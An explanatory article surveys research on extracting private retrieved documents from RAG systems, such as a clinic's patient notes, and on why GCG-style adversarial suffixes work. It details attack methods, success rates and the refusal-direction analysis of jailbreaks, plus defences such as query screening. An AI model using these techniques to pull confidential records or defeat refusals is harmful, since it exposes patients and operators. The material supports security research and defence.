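# Why Adversarial Suffixes Against Language Models Are Robust, and Whether Prompt Filtering and Other Defences Can Stop Verbatim Leakage from RAG Systems

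## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how it leaks

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced by Patrick Lewis and colleagues in 2020, is a design for question-answering systems. Software searches a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. An organisation can therefore use a general-purpose model to answer questions about documents that were not in its training data, and can change those documents at any time without any retraining. Answers based on retrieved text also tend to contain fewer made-up claims.

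Many of these knowledge bases are private. Keeping private text out of a model's training data helps protect it, because models memorise some of what they train on and can reproduce it later. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that adding retrieval also made models less likely to reproduce memorised training text. But retrieved documents pass through the model whenever a query calls them up, and users can often get the model to print them word for word, which is called verbatim leakage. Sometimes a plain request is enough. In other cases, the attacker appends an adversarial suffix, a short string that an optimisation program has tuned to change the model's behaviour. Some of these suffixes also work on questions, documents and models that were not used in the tuning.

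### One query through the pipeline

A clinic might run an assistant for its patients with a knowledge base that holds case notes on earlier patients. The clinic wants the assistant to draw on these notes without showing them to anyone. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 studies of such chatbots. Many answer from guidelines and textbooks, but one searches electronic medical records. The review includes clinical histories, laboratory results and medication lists among the data that such systems handle.

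*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before any patient asks a question. Software cuts each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. By default, OpenAI's file-search tool makes chunks of 800 tokens, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours. Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, so a chunk of 800 holds roughly 600 English words and could easily contain a patient's entire note.

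Retrieval begins when a patient types a query, say "How long does a cough usually last after pneumonia?" The component that does the searching, the retriever, computes an embedding for the query and picks the chunks nearest to it:

$$R(q, D) = \{d \in D : \mathrm{dist}(e_q, e_d) \text{ is among the } k \text{ smallest}\}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $D$ the knowledge base, $e_q$ and $e_d$ the embeddings of the query and of a chunk, and $k$ the number of chunks the operator wants. Zeng and colleagues mostly used $k = 2$; OpenAI's tool passes on up to 20. Some retrievers match keywords as well as embeddings, or instead of them. The formula ranks chunks by similarity alone, regardless of confidentiality, so the nearest chunks for the cough question may well be the notes of two named people who had pneumonia, including anything else their doctors recorded about them.

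For the generation stage, software joins everything into one prompt. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MARAGE*, write it as

$$p = s \parallel d \parallel q$$

where $s$ is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), $d$ the retrieved text, $q$ the query, and the bars mean "followed by". The patient sees only the answer. The model, however, gets the clinic's instructions, two strangers' case notes and the patient's question as a single sequence of tokens. Labels or markers may separate the parts, but those are tokens too.

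### Why nothing stops the model from copying

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid p, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

This procedure can output a copy of a case note. If the prompt makes the note's first word the most likely opening, and each later word the most likely continuation, the model reproduces the note. Each copied word also makes the next one more likely, because the model is then partway through a passage that is in its context. The procedure never checks where a token came from or who may see it.

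In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. A programmer can specify which part of a database request is a command and which is data, and the database engine will never mix them up. Current language models enforce no such boundary. The clinic's instruction to keep notes confidential, the notes, and the patient's query all affect the same next-token probabilities. Training a model to give more weight to the operator's instructions or refuse suspicious requests often helps, but it makes copying less likely, not impossible.

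The operator also can't simply train the model to stop copying, because good answers depend on it. An assistant that reports a drug dose has to reproduce the number exactly. In *LeakDojo*, a framework for testing leakage attacks against many RAG configurations, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that configurations whose answers followed the retrieved text more closely also leaked more. Leakage also rose with a model's score on a test of instruction-following (a correlation of 0.58). This correlation is moderate and comes from a small set of models, so it is weak grounds for predicting how any particular model will behave, but it is some evidence against the hope that better models will make the problem disappear.

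### What the attacker can do

The attacker is an ordinary user who types queries into the clinic's assistant and reads the answers. The attacker controls all of $q$ and nothing else, so cannot change the system prompt, the choice of chunks or the retriever's settings. The attacker also does not know what the documents contain, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can guess the documents' general topic, which is easy for a clinic. The attacker tries to collect as many different chunks as possible in a limited number of queries, 200 in their tests.

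This is black-box access, meaning the attacker sees only the model's answers. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Tuning an adversarial suffix normally requires white-box access, but the attacker can tune one on a freely downloadable model and then paste it into the clinic's chat window.

This threat model leaves out much that a real clinic would worry about. Bodea and colleagues also describe badly secured storage, staff with too much access, and logs that keep sensitive answers. These problems can leak data without the model copying anything, and they need other remedies.

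An attacking query must make the retriever fetch text worth stealing and make the model print it. Zeng and colleagues therefore built their queries from two parts, some text on the topic of interest followed by a command. The parts can interfere with each other because the retriever embeds the whole query. For example, a very long command reduced the number of documents that their queries fetched.

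### What counts as a leak

Suppose the retrieved chunk reads "Anna Berg takes 20 mg of fluoxetine every morning for panic attacks", and the assistant prints "Anna Berg takes 20 mg of fluoxetine each morning for panic attacks". Researchers score such outputs in two main ways.

Under exact match, an attempt succeeds only if the whole retrieved text appears, unbroken, somewhere in the output, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. The attempt above fails because of "each". ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the original gives recall, the share of the original recovered. Eleven of the twelve words in Anna Berg's note reappear in order, so recall is 11/12, or 0.92. Dividing by the length of the output gives precision, and some studies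 report a blend of the two.

A low exact-match score is therefore poor evidence of safety. If a model reproduces a 600-word note with a single error, exact match counts the attack as a failure even though the patient has lost their privacy. ROUGE-L handles that case well but does badly with paraphrase. "Ms Berg is on a daily antidepressant because of her panic attacks" shares only four words in order with the original, for a recall of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues count a leak only when recall exceeds 0.5, so they would not count this sentence, although it reveals the diagnosis. A defence against verbatim copying may do nothing to stop leakage by paraphrase.

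Some disclosure of retrieved text is also necessary to answer the user's question. *RAGLeak* (2026), which studies models with a planted hidden trigger (a different threat from the one here), gives an example from a collection of company emails. A user asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the retriever finds an email that contains them along with several email addresses, a physical address, and telephone and fax numbers. Only the dates answer the question, so printing the other details is leakage. A filter that blocked every overlap with the retrieved text would also block the dates.

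### Plain requests are often enough

An attacker can cause this leakage without an optimised string. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, asked models in ordinary English to repeat the text that came before the question. Their knowledge base consisted of 1,165 Wikipedia articles created after 1 November 2023. The models had probably not seen these articles in training, so any copying would have come from the prompt. A keyword retriever supplied one chunk of up to 256 tokens for each of 230 questions. The questions came from an old dataset and mostly had little to do with the articles, but this mattered little because a retriever returns the closest chunk even when the match is poor.

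The team tested ten models that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what a prompt asks. All ten had also had some safety training. Nine had average ROUGE-L scores of about 70 to 99 out of 100, while SOLAR-10.7b scored 46.1. Llama2-Chat-7b scored 80.4, and Qwen1.5-Chat-72b scored 99.2, which is close to perfect copying. In a comparison of four models with their untuned versions, instruction tuning raised the score by 66 points on average. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more likely to obey a request to repeat its retrieved text.

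One short chunk is easy to copy, and these were bare research set-ups, so Qi and colleagues next tested GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT to which their makers can attach private files. The chatbots refused the simple request or returned nothing. A more elaborate request, also written by hand, worked on all 25 GPTs the team picked, 17 of them at the first query and the other eight at the second. Each query extracted about 750 words on average.

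The team also tried to rebuild whole collections with 100 queries each. They recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word novel, or about 32,000 words, and 3.22% of the 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection, or about 50,000 words. For a clinic, the number of words matters more than the percentage, since a small fraction of a large archive can still cover many patients. The novel was the easier target because the queries covered it chapter by chapter and the model may have known the text from training.

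Those tests date from March 2024, but newer models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the attack on GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash, both from late 2025, with four knowledge bases. By their 0.5 threshold, between 77.5% and 99.5% of queries caused a leak with GPT-5.1, and between 82.5% and 98% did with Gemini-3-flash. These systems had no dedicated defences.

They also found that the total amount leaked is close to the product of how often the model copies and how many new chunks the queries retrieve. With GPT-5.1 and a collection of company emails, 77.5% of queries caused a leak, and the queries retrieved 47.3% of the maximum possible number of chunks. The product is 36.7%, and the measured leakage was 36.8%. An operator can therefore reduce leakage by making the model copy less or by making the retriever return less.

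Zeng and colleagues report the results closest to the clinic's situation, using a knowledge base of 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They sent GPT-3.5 250 queries, each combining random web text with a plain command, and 115 returned at least 20 tokens verbatim from the conversations. When the queries named particular diseases instead of using random text, the number rose to 183.

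### How a program finds an adversarial suffix

A plain request for the context is easy to recognise, and a model can learn to refuse it, but an adversarial suffix need not look like a request at all. Most of the research is based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method Zou, Wang and colleagues devised in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to make models answer harmful questions they would otherwise refuse.

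The attacker first chooses a target, the text that the model should produce. Zou and colleagues used an opening phrase that agrees to the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing usually carries on. Next comes a way of keeping score. Since a model assigns a probability to every possible output, the attacker can put any candidate suffix after the query and read off how probable the target has become. The program works with the negative logarithm of that probability, the loss:

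$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt with suffix})$$

Raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 6.9 to 0.7. Finding the suffix with the lowest loss is hard because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move one word slightly towards another and see whether that helps. Trying every suffix is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{45}$ different suffixes of ten tokens.

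GCG gets around this by using the model's gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. The gradients give a rough and often wrong estimate of which swaps would help, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats from the new suffix. On the open model Vicuna-7B, this search got the model to output 88 of 100 target strings exactly. An older method that considers swaps at only one position in each round produced 25.

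A suffix tuned on one question may not work on another. Zou and colleagues therefore searched for a single suffix that lowered the total loss across many questions and more than one model.

To attack a RAG system, one can use the retrieved text as the target instead of an agreement to do something harmful, as Hu and colleagues did with MARAGE. The attacker has never seen the clinic's notes, so they have to tune the suffix on other documents and hope it also works on the notes.

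## What it means for an adversarial suffix to be robust

Researchers call a suffix robust when it keeps working after conditions change, but the word can stand for four separate claims:

- The suffix works on new prompts. For the clinic, these are questions and case notes that played no part in the tuning.
- The suffix works on a new model, such as the one behind the clinic's assistant.
- The suffix keeps working through a long output, so that the model copies a whole case note and not just its first line.
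- The suffix works against a defence, for example a filter that checks queries before they reach the model.

A suffix can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a success rate means little until one knows which test produced it. The vocabulary doesn't help, because some researchers call a suffix universal when it works on many prompts and others when it works on many models. The clearer usage ties universality to prompts. For a model $m$ and a set of prompts $X$, the universality of a suffix $a$ is the share of prompts on which it succeeds:

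$$U_m(a) = \frac{\text{number of prompts in } X \text{ on which } a \text{ succeeds with model } m}{|X|}$$

A suffix's universality can vary with the model, the set of prompts and the definition of success. The other three claims each change one part of the formula. Transfer to another model replaces $m$, a long output makes success harder to achieve, and a defence adds something around $m$.

### New prompts

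A suffix tuned on a single instruction usually generalises to others to some extent, even though the tuning doesn't reward it for doing so. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) measured this generalisation in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, tuning each suffix on one harmful instruction. They then appended each suffix to each of 741 harmful instructions, producing nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each response from 0 to 1 for how far the attack had succeeded, and a grade of 0.65 or more counted as a success.

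Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 instructions (about 15). The strongest worked on 20% to 60%. So a typical suffix is weak, and an attacker who wants a strong one may have to make many and keep the best.

These figures also depend heavily on the model. In a smaller comparison, Ben-Tov and colleagues tuned suffixes on ten instructions, three times over, for each of three models. The average suffix worked on 35% of the test instructions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% with Gemma2-2B and 2% with Llama-3.1-8B. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), 552 of 40,000 suffix-prompt pairs succeeded on Llama-3.2-1B, a similarly low 1.4%. Some suffixes failed on the prompt they came from but worked on others.

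The usual way to make a suffix more universal is to tune it on many instructions at once, as Zou and colleagues did. Tuning one suffix on ten instructions takes as much computation as tuning ten suffixes on one instruction each, and the second approach sometimes produces a more universal suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the two approaches three times per model. The most universal of the ten single-instruction suffixes beat the suffix tuned on ten instructions in all three comparisons with Qwen2.5, in two with Llama-3.1, and in none with Gemma2.

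Many older studies counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this method significantly overestimates how often attacks work. For instance, some of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes got the model to agree to a request and then decline it in the next sentence. Verbatim leakage is easier to score because researchers can compare the output with the retrieved text.

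All these results concern harmful requests, where the suffix is tuned to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase that hardly varies between requests. In an attack on the clinic, the target text is different for every case note, so the suffix has to make the model repeat whatever text is in the prompt. The jailbreak studies don't establish that a short string can do this.

### New models and defences

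A suffix that works on many prompts may still be useless on another model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tuned GCG suffixes on 25 harmful instructions and tested them across 13 open models. On four models whose safety training consisted only of imitating example responses, the suffixes generalised strongly to new prompts, increasing harmful answers more on 25 new instructions than on the original 25.

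Transfer between models was much less reliable. Meade and colleagues also tuned suffixes on the groups of models that Zou and colleagues had found to give good transfer. On average, these suffixes did not increase harmful answers on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta, three models whose safety training had used comparisons between better and worse responses. Suffixes tuned on Llama2-7B-Chat did not work reliably even on Llama2-13B-Chat, a larger version of the same model.

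The same gap appears with newer models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied AI agents that read emails and web pages while carrying out a user's task. The attacker hides instructions in the emails or pages, surrounded by GCG-tuned tokens, to make the agent do something unauthorised, such as sending an email. The researchers tuned the tokens on Qwen3-4B across 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, then tested them on other models. This comparison includes only attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

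The attacks succeeded in 47.5% of runs on Qwen3-4B itself, 36% on Qwen3-32B (a larger model from the same family) and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates don't predict how well a leakage suffix would work, because making an agent act is a different goal from making a model copy a document. But they do show that an attack can work on many tasks without working on many models, and that this holds for models from 2025 as well as those from 2023.

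An attack that works on many models can still fail almost completely once the operator adds a filter. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Qi and colleagues' plain request for the retrieved text, and it caused a leak on at least 47.5% of queries for every pairing of six models with four knowledge bases. In a later test with DeepSeek-V3 and a collection of financial texts, the request leaked 57.5% of the maximum possible number of chunks, but only 0.2% when a second model screened the queries first. An optimised suffix might be harder to recognise than an open request, but success on six models would not be evidence of that.

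Ben-Tov and colleagues saw something similar with GCG suffixes. They assembled 1,500 attack prompts for each of three models, and about 60% of the prompts succeeded. When they weakened some of the internal connections through which the user's text influences the start of the answer, the success rate fell to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. More universal suffixes tended to rely more heavily on these connections, so their universality probably gives them little protection against this defence.

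### Copying retrieved text: the MARAGE tests

Hu and colleagues' MARAGE, from February 2025, addresses the clinic's problem directly by searching for one string that makes the model copy the retrieved text whatever the question. GCG is poorly suited to this because each of its many trial runs needs more computation when the target is a document of several hundred tokens instead of a short phrase. MARAGE instead works on the numbers that represent the suffix's tokens inside the model, shifting them slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. The shifted numbers usually don't match any real token, so at each step the program finds the nearest real tokens, measures the loss with those, and uses the result to decide on the next shift. The loss gives extra weight to the beginning of the document because a model that has started copying tends to continue. Like GCG, MARAGE can also add up the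 losses of several models.

Hu and colleagues tested MARAGE on five open models with six to eight billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-J-6B, Vicuna-7B, OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they tuned a suffix on 50 texts from Rag-12000, a collection of varied web pages. They then tested the suffix on other texts from Rag-12000 and, with no further tuning, on three other collections: one of biomedical passages, one of prompts with one to five retrieved chunks, and one of texts written by ChatGPT.

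The team compared MARAGE with three other attacks. Zeng and colleagues' attack is a plain command to repeat the context. GCG was run with the retrieved text as its target. PLeak, an earlier method for extracting system prompts, optimises towards the target in stages, beginning with the opening tokens.

The collections differ in length and in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

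$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. The table gives the exact-match scores for Llama-3.

| Collection | Average tokens | Perplexity | Plain command | GCG | PLeak | MARAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
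| Rag-12000 (web pages) | 830 | 12.9 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.796 |
| Rag-minibioasq (biomedical) | 160 | 10.5 | 0.217 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.883 |
| Rag-v1 (one to five chunks) | 686 | 6.2 | 0.263 | 0.140 | 0.013 | 0.953 |
| Rag-synthetic (by ChatGPT) | 297 | 4.2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.980 |

MARAGE had the highest exact-match score in all 20 pairings of a model with a collection, and its score exceeded 0.8 in 12 of them. Its lead was sometimes smaller than with Llama-3. With Vicuna and Rag-v1, for example, MARAGE scored 0.947 and GCG scored 0.923.

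A suffix tuned on 50 web pages extracted unrelated biomedical passages, which is good evidence that it is robust to new prompts. A suffix tuned on only five texts scored 0.420 on the biomedical passages, compared with 0.883 for the one tuned on 50, presumably because it fitted the five texts too closely.

PLeak's results show that a suffix can be robust to new prompts without being robust over a long output. Its Llama-3 suffix was also tuned on Rag-12000, yet it scored only 0.006 on other pages from Rag-12000 and 0.650 on the unfamiliar biomedical passages, which are about a fifth as long. Some drop is expected from the scoring alone. If a model copied each token correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 160-token text 85% of the time and an 830-token text 44% of the time. PLeak's drop is far bigger, but it also depends on the model, since PLeak scored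 at least 0.768 on every collection with OPT.

A suffix that withstands a defence doesn't necessarily transfer to another model either. On Llama-3, MARAGE kept almost its full score when the system prompt forbade copying, but a suffix tuned only on Llama-3 scored less than half as high on Vicuna as on Llama-3.

Hu and colleagues conclude that less predictable text is harder to extract. MARAGE's scores on Llama-3 fit this conclusion, rising consistently as perplexity falls. The pattern is less clear in its average scores across all five models, which were 0.73 on Rag-12000, 0.78 on the biomedical passages, 0.92 on Rag-v1 and 0.91 on the synthetic texts. The last two collections are the most predictable, and they scored about the same. The four collections also differ in subject and format, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of perplexity. But the long, predictable texts of Rag-v1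 were easier to extract than the short, less predictable biomedical ones, so length was not the main obstacle for MARAGE. For the clinic, this might mean that formulaic discharge letters are more exposed than a doctor's idiosyncratic notes.

Mistral was the hardest of the five models to extract from, with the lowest MARAGE score on every collection (0.468 on Rag-12000). The order is reversed for harmful requests. *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defences against suffixes, reports that GCG suffixes tuned directly on the target model succeeded 77% of the time on Mistral and 5% on Llama-3-8B. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't assume a model that resists jailbreaks will also resist copying. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a case note isn't harmful in itself.

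### Limits of the MARAGE tests

The comparison put GCG at a disadvantage. To keep the computation manageable, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of candidate tokens that GCG tries in each round from 512 to 16, which they acknowledge hurt its performance. The reduction may have been especially harmful because GCG seems to depend on trying many candidates. In one of Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a version that picked its swaps at random did about as well as the version guided by gradients. With all 512 candidates, GCG's score could be a good deal higher than the reported 0.048.

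MARAGE's scores depend on how the software picks tokens. In a separate test with Llama-3 and the biomedical passages, the suffix scored 0.883 under beam search, which follows several possible outputs in parallel and returns one of the most probable. It scored 0.693 when the software drew each token at random according to its probability, as chat services commonly do, and 0.647 when the software always took the most likely token. The main results for Llama-3 include the same 0.883, so they probably all come from beam search. A clinic whose assistant samples tokens at random might see somewhat lower rates, but that would offer little protection, because many of the failed attempts still produced text close in meaning to the original.

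A more serious gap is that the experiments had no retriever. Each collection already paired questions with texts, and Hu and colleagues put a text and its question into a prompt and added the suffix. They argue that success on four varied collections shows that the attack works whatever the retriever's settings. The results support the claim that the model will copy many kinds of text. But a working retriever would embed the suffix along with the question, and its odd tokens could change which chunks come back. Attaching the same suffix to every query could also pull the queries towards the same few chunks.

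Zhang and colleagues' tests, which did use a retriever, show how much this can matter. One of their attacks made GPT-5.1 leak on every query to a collection of scientific texts, but it retrieved so few different chunks that total leakage was only 7% of the maximum. Testing MARAGE in a similar way would be fairly easy, since both LeakDojo and *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) include real retrievers.

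The models tested are the other large gap. All five were small even for early 2025, and two of them, GPT-J (2021) and OPT (2022), had no instruction tuning. There appears to be no later version of the study and no published test of MARAGE on a model from 2026, so it is unclear how much an optimised suffix would add on current systems. The plain command that scored 0.082 on Llama-3 caused a leak on 84.5% to 100% of queries to GPT-5.1 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, depending on the knowledge base. Their 0.5 threshold is looser than exact match, but a rate that high leaves little room for improvement with a suffix. The same command worked on only 0.2% to 13.7% of queries to DeepSeek-V3, so an optimised suffix would help an attacker more there, if it worked on that model at all.

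## Suffixes move the model away from refusing

The strongest of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes worked on hundreds of harmful instructions, although each was found using only one. Such a suffix presumably acts on something the instructions share, and one thing they share is that a safety-trained model would normally refuse them. Researchers can estimate how close a model is to refusing from the numbers it computes before it writes its first word, then measure how a suffix changes that estimate.

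### The refusal direction

When a model processes a prompt, every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Later layers work from these numbers, and the final layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. In the five models that Hu and colleagues attacked with MARAGE, each list contains 4,096 numbers. We can treat each list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and describe the distances and directions between activations.

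Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in this space that controls refusal. To compute it, one runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at the last token of each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The last token is the natural choice because only its activation can depend on the whole prompt. Each layer gives a different $v$, and researchers keep the one that changes the model's behaviour most.

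A difference between two averages could reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets, such as their vocabulary. The evidence that $v$ relates to refusal comes from editing the activations. Adding $v$ while the model processes a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, and removing the component along $v$ makes it answer harmful prompts. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough to turn refusals of harmful requests on and off, and using up to five at once added little.

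Directions other than $v$ can also control refusal. In versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions control refusal. Wang and colleagues found that three ways of computing the direction gave different directions that worked about equally well. A suffix could therefore move the activation away from refusal in a direction that $v$ only partly captures.

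It is also unclear how much $v$ represents refusal rather than harmfulness, since it comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured the two separately. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model's internal harmfulness signal stayed high. Attacks that argue persuasively for the request sometimes also reversed the harmfulness signal.

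### Measuring what a suffix does

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to define three quantities. The refusal connectivity of prompt $i$ measures how far its activation $a_i$ lies along $v$:

$$s_i = \langle a_i, v \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. The suffix push is the amount by which connectivity falls when the attacker appends suffix $j$, changing the activation to $a_{ij}$:

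$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle a_i, v \rangle - \langle a_{ij}, v \rangle$$

A positive push moves the model away from refusing, and a negative one moves it closer. The suffix will also move the activation in directions unrelated to $v$. To measure this orthogonal shift, one removes the component along $v$ from both activations and takes the distance between what remains:

$$\delta_{ij} = \left\| (a_{ij} - p(a_{ij})) - (a_i - p(a_i)) \right\|, \qquad p(a) = \frac{\langle a, v \rangle}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

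Suppose that, in two dimensions, the refusal direction $v$ is $(1,0)$ and a harmful prompt has the activation $(5,1)$. Its connectivity is $5 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 5$. A suffix changes the activation to $(1,3)$, which has a connectivity of 1, so the push is $5 - 1 = 4$. Removing the components along $v$, which are $(5,0)$ and $(1,0)$, leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,3)$. These are 2 apart, so the orthogonal shift is 2.

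A suffix that changed the activation to $(1,-1)$ would also have a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 2, even though it moved the activation the opposite way on the second axis. With 4,096 dimensions, the orthogonal shift combines movement in 4,095 of them. A large value means that the suffix changed a lot, but we can't tell from it what changed.

### Which suffixes succeed

Ball and colleagues ran the same experiment on four safety-trained models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They took 100 harmful questions and used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then analysed how well each suffix worked on the other 99 questions, giving 990,000 prompt-suffix pairs per model. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was a successful jailbreak. A research assistant checked 2,000 of these verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

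On each model, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the alignment between harmful prompts and the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it. To compare the push with the other two quantities, the team fitted a regression for the probability $P_{ij}$ that suffix $j$ works on prompt $i$. Leaving out some terms for interactions between the quantities, which had mostly small effects, it has the form

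$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 \Delta_{ij} + \beta_3 \delta_{ij} + u_i + w_j$$

The terms $u_i$ and $w_j$ account for prompts that are unusually easy to jailbreak and suffixes that are unusually strong, which makes this a mixed-effects regression. Without them, the analysis would treat the 990,000 pairs as independent, even though each suffix appears in 99 pairs and each question in 9,900. The team also rescaled each quantity to have a standard deviation of 1 so that the coefficients are comparable.

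Ball and colleagues published these results in revised form in 2026:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by these quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variance explained with $u_i$ and $w_j$ included | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

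Push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so their practical effect depends on the initial chance of success. For Qwen, the regression predicts a 2.9% chance of success for a pair that is average in every respect, and 39% if the push is one standard deviation higher. For Llama-3.2, the same increase raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

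Connectivity has a negative coefficient, so a prompt that starts further along the refusal direction is harder to jailbreak with a given push. Tested alone, connectivity had a significant effect only on Vicuna, probably because the starting value seems to matter less than the connectivity that remains once the suffix is in place. That remainder is connectivity minus push ($5 - 4 = 1$ in the example).

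On its own, the orthogonal shift predicted success on all four models, but when the regression also included the push, the shift's coefficient was small and varied in sign. Suffixes that push hard probably also disturb the activation in other ways, which would make the orthogonal shift look more important than it is.

The explanation is weakest for Llama-3.2, where suffixes rarely transferred to new prompts. The three quantities account for 19% of the variance, and another 47% comes from differences between individual prompts and suffixes that the three quantities don't capture. Something besides push makes some suffixes work on this model, and the regression can't identify it.

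The similarity between two prompts also only weakly predicts whether a suffix made for one will work on the other. In a separate regression, it explained at most 4.8% of the variance in transfer when measured with the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% with an independent embedding model. So a suffix made for a question about fraud should be only slightly more likely to work on another fraud question than on one about weapons. This fits the idea that suffixes act on the model's tendency to refuse, which has little to do with the subject of the question.

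### Does the push cause success?

A regression can't show whether a large push causes a suffix to succeed. A model that is about to comply will have different activations from one that is about to refuse, whatever the reason, so the push might accompany success without causing it.

Ball and colleagues therefore changed GCG's loss to reward push as well as the target phrase. On Llama-3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 pairs. Because they changed only the loss, the increase is causal evidence that searching for push produces suffixes that transfer better. The benefit is probably exaggerated, though, because 855 is the best result from six versions that weighted push differently. Two of the six did worse than ordinary GCG.

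Both success rates are also very low, at 1.4% and 2.1%, so a suffix clearly needs more than push to succeed on this model. Rewarding the orthogonal shift also raised successes, from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 pairs in the best of another six versions. This relative gain is larger, but it comes from a much smaller sample. It suggests that movement away from $v$ is one of several causes of success.

The team also tested connectivity by having Vicuna reword each harmful question ten times without changing its meaning. As expected, suffixes worked less often on wordings that lay further along the refusal direction. But the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so changes in connectivity accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in success.

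### Why this can't fully explain copying

All of these experiments used harmful questions, for which the model has roughly two options, to refuse or to comply, so making refusal less likely makes compliance more likely. But making refusal less likely doesn't necessarily make a model copy a case note. If a patient asks how long a cough usually lasts after pneumonia, an assistant with no tendency to refuse will simply answer the question. When a plain command to repeat the context failed, Hu and colleagues found that some models refused and others answered the question in their own way.

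A suffix that makes a model copy must therefore do more than prevent refusal. Two of the models in the MARAGE tests, GPT-J and OPT, had no safety training. On the web pages, MARAGE still reached exact-match scores of 0.772 on GPT-J and 0.886 on OPT, compared with 0.196 and 0.596 for the plain command. If these models had little or no refusal to suppress, the suffix must have gained its advantage in another way. This is an inference from the scores, since Hu and colleagues examined activations only in Llama-3 and were not looking for a refusal direction.

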